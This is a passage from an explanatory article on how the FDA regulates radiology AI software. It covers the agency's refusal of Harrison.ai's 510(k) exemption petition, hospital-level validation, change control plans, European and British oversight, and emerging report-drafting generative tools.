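The FDA replied in a 16-page letter, which Carey quotes in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. According to *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026), the agency argued that the exemption would be against the public interest and that the FDA had no legal power to grant it. The law lets the FDA exempt a type of class II device only if it finds that clearance is unnecessary to assure safety and effectiveness. Harrison.ai had argued that its proposal was within the agency's existing powers.

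The FDA's central argument in the letter is that a clearance is a judgement about one product. It shows that the product is equivalent to an earlier one, not that the company would follow the same methods next time or that those methods would suit another task. The FDA wrote that the manufacturer might not even have experience with the methods, presumably because it can acquire a cleared product that someone else developed.

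The FDA then listed what developers have to work out anew for each task. A developer needs people from several disciplines who understand the clinical routine, the benefit doctors want and the risks to patients. It also needs a way to collect enough data representative of those patients, and a suitable reference standard. The cases in other fields depended on these same points. A team that had learned to separate X-rays with chest drains from those without would know something valuable about collapsed lungs, but that wouldn't help it understand why an eye photograph can't show swelling of the macula.

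Detection software and diagnostic software are tested differently, even when they examine the same organ. Detection software has to find a lump that nobody has pointed out, while diagnostic software has to score one that the doctor has already chosen. A company could therefore make good diagnostic software and poor detection software.

The FDA's most striking evidence concerns holds. When reviewers find a submission inadequate, they stop the review clock until the company sends more information. In Carey's account, the FDA looked at several years of submissions it had cleared under one product code for detection or diagnosis software, and found that it had put every one on hold, always partly because of the methods or results of performance testing. Many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software. Harrison.ai instead refers to all submissions filed, and says performance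 testing was a reason in most cases.

Both versions weaken the case for letting experienced companies test their own products. Harrison.ai instead concludes from the same figure that a standard nobody meets at the first attempt may be a poor one. That is a reasonable argument, and the FDA could at least be explaining its requirements badly. The count can't show which view is right, because a company might have answered a hold with a new study, a narrower claim or a clearer description of its existing study. If the FDA published how often each happened, outsiders could judge whether its reviewers were catching unsafe software or asking for better paperwork. Duke's committee is hard to judge for the same reason.

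### Errors that the reader cannot see

One of the FDA's criteria for exempting a device is that users can readily detect any change that makes it less safe before it causes harm, or that such a change would not materially raise the risk of injury or a wrong diagnosis. Harrison.ai's petition argued that licensed radiologists would notice such changes by looking at the images or through routine testing.

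The FDA disagreed. A radiologist often doesn't know a patient's true condition when the software gives its answer, and may not find out until after a misdiagnosis. Without a biopsy, a doctor can't tell for certain whether an area marked on a screening mammogram is cancer.

This argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. A radiologist can easily dismiss a mark on a rib that the software has labelled as a collapsed lung. A faint shadow in dense breast tissue is much harder to judge, and the software is supposed to help most with subtle cases like that. With triage software, the problem is a missed alert. The scan stays in its normal place in the queue, a radiologist reads it correctly hours later, and nothing in the image shows that the patient should have been seen sooner.

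If the FDA is right that radiologists can't be relied on to notice an unsafe change in an exempt product, bedside checking is also a limited safeguard for software the agency has already cleared.

### What clearance leaves to hospitals

The FDA's refusal left the first check with manufacturers and its own staff, and the rest of the work with hospitals. RSNA reports that many practices find that AI tools do not perform as expected on their own patients and have to test them before use. These practices use cleared products. A threshold that works in one hospital can fail in another, as the hip-fracture model's did at Stanford, and the FDA does not set thresholds for individual hospitals.

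The College's complaint about unpaid work therefore also applies to cleared software, although the exemption would have made the problem worse. The FDA's decision to keep its review does not fund monitoring at small practices.

Hospitals also have no good way to report what they find. The FDA's database of device problems relies on people filing complaints. The College points out that a radiologist who disagrees with the software writes her own conclusion in the report and doesn't file a complaint, because that would interrupt her work. RSNA wants vendors and users to report deviations directly to the FDA. It also wants vendors to keep a public version history and provide access to old versions, so that hospitals can trace a sudden change.

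The FDA pointed companies to predetermined change control plans in place of the exemption. A company describes its planned updates and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the product. The company can then make those updates without a new submission. The agency has been adding this approach to its rules, for example in an order on quantitative imaging software, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (Federal Register, 2026).

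Such plans suit a case like the breast-screening program Transpara, whose new version scored some cancers differently from the old one, because a plan would have set beforehand how large a shift was acceptable. They do much less to address Harrison.ai's main complaint, because a plan to improve a product is different from permission to add dozens of new findings. The plans are voluntary, but RSNA would make them compulsory and let radiologists ask for changes to them.

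### Expert panels in Europe and Britain

Neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom routinely puts imaging software before an expert panel, so faster expert review probably doesn't explain the wider choice of software there. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, organisations called notified bodies check most devices that carry more than minimal risk. They have to consult panels of outside specialists, coordinated by the European Medicines Agency, only for certain high-risk implants and some devices that deliver drugs, not for imaging software. The European Commission proposed a revision of the regulation in December 2025, so the panels' role may change. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has sought outside advice more on general policy than on single products. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission on the Regulation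 of AI in Healthcare to advise on new rules. British experts have had more power over whether software is used than over whether it is sold. In 2021, the UK National Screening Committee kept AI out of routine breast screening, although companies could already sell it. In the United States, by contrast, the FDA's staff do more before a product goes on sale, and no national committee decides whether hospitals should use it.

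### Software that drafts the report

The FDA's approach depends on knowing what a product is for, so that testers can choose cases and a reference standard. This approach is hard to apply to software that drafts whole radiology reports, because the software can mention almost anything. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive, a trade news site.

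Several companies are trying to be first. The FDA has given some of them Breakthrough designation, which brings closer contact with the agency during development and faster review, but not permission to sell.

| Software | What it does | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHealth's Chest XRay | Marks suspected abnormalities, using a foundation model | Cleared through 510(k), September |
| Cognita CXR | Drafts chest X-ray reports | Breakthrough designation, March |
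| Aidoc's chest X-ray feature | Drafts reports covering more than 100 findings | Breakthrough designation, June |
| Harrison.ai's drafting software | Drafts reports from the scan, earlier scans and the patient's history | Breakthrough designation, November |
| HOPPR's Presto | Drafts reports from the findings of other AI models | On sale, June |

DeepHealth's clearance (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026) shows that the underlying technology is not the obstacle. The product marks areas on an image, as older detection software does, so the FDA could review it in the usual way. Cognita belongs to Mosaic Clinical Technologies, Nina Kottler's company. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports preliminary data in which it made reading 18% more efficient. *Aidoc wins breakthrough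 nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) covers Aidoc's product.

Harrison.ai announced its own designation in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). In a pilot study, radiologists finished reports 49% faster when they saw a draft. In a separate internal test on 14 important findings, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities an unaided radiologist had missed. That is promising, but it does not show how many of those abnormalities a radiologist would accept on seeing the draft, or how many other abnormalities she would overlook because the draft left them out. The time saved makes the second question more pressing. The company says 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation, so the designation is a poor guide to when, or whether, hospitals will be able to buy the software.

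Presto is hard to classify. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes a tool that takes findings from whichever models a practice has chosen and puts them into each radiologist's own template. A radiologist who edits a finished-looking report is in much the same position whichever program wrote it, though a practice might reasonably see Presto's work as typing. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on sale are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with companies concentrating on administrative work.

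The FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's paper raises the idea of assessing such software somewhat as the profession assesses doctors, with examinations, supervision and public reporting, because nobody can test every possible input and output. Clinicians would have to write and mark the examinations, so outside experts could have a larger part than they do in a 510(k) review. One weakness is that examiners can't assume software that diagnoses difficult cases correctly will also manage the easy ones, as they can with a doctor. The COVID-19 detectors passed their own tests, but their answers changed when someone swapped a letter in the corner of the X-ray.

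The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Harrison.ai proposed a similar exchange, but under this approach the FDA would decide product by product. The FDA rejected the company's petition partly because it gave the agency no way to evaluate each manufacturer's monitoring plan. RSNA's objection would apply to both approaches, since it considers the existing systems for monitoring AI devices after release underdeveloped. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but that, in her experience, "that's not always happening."
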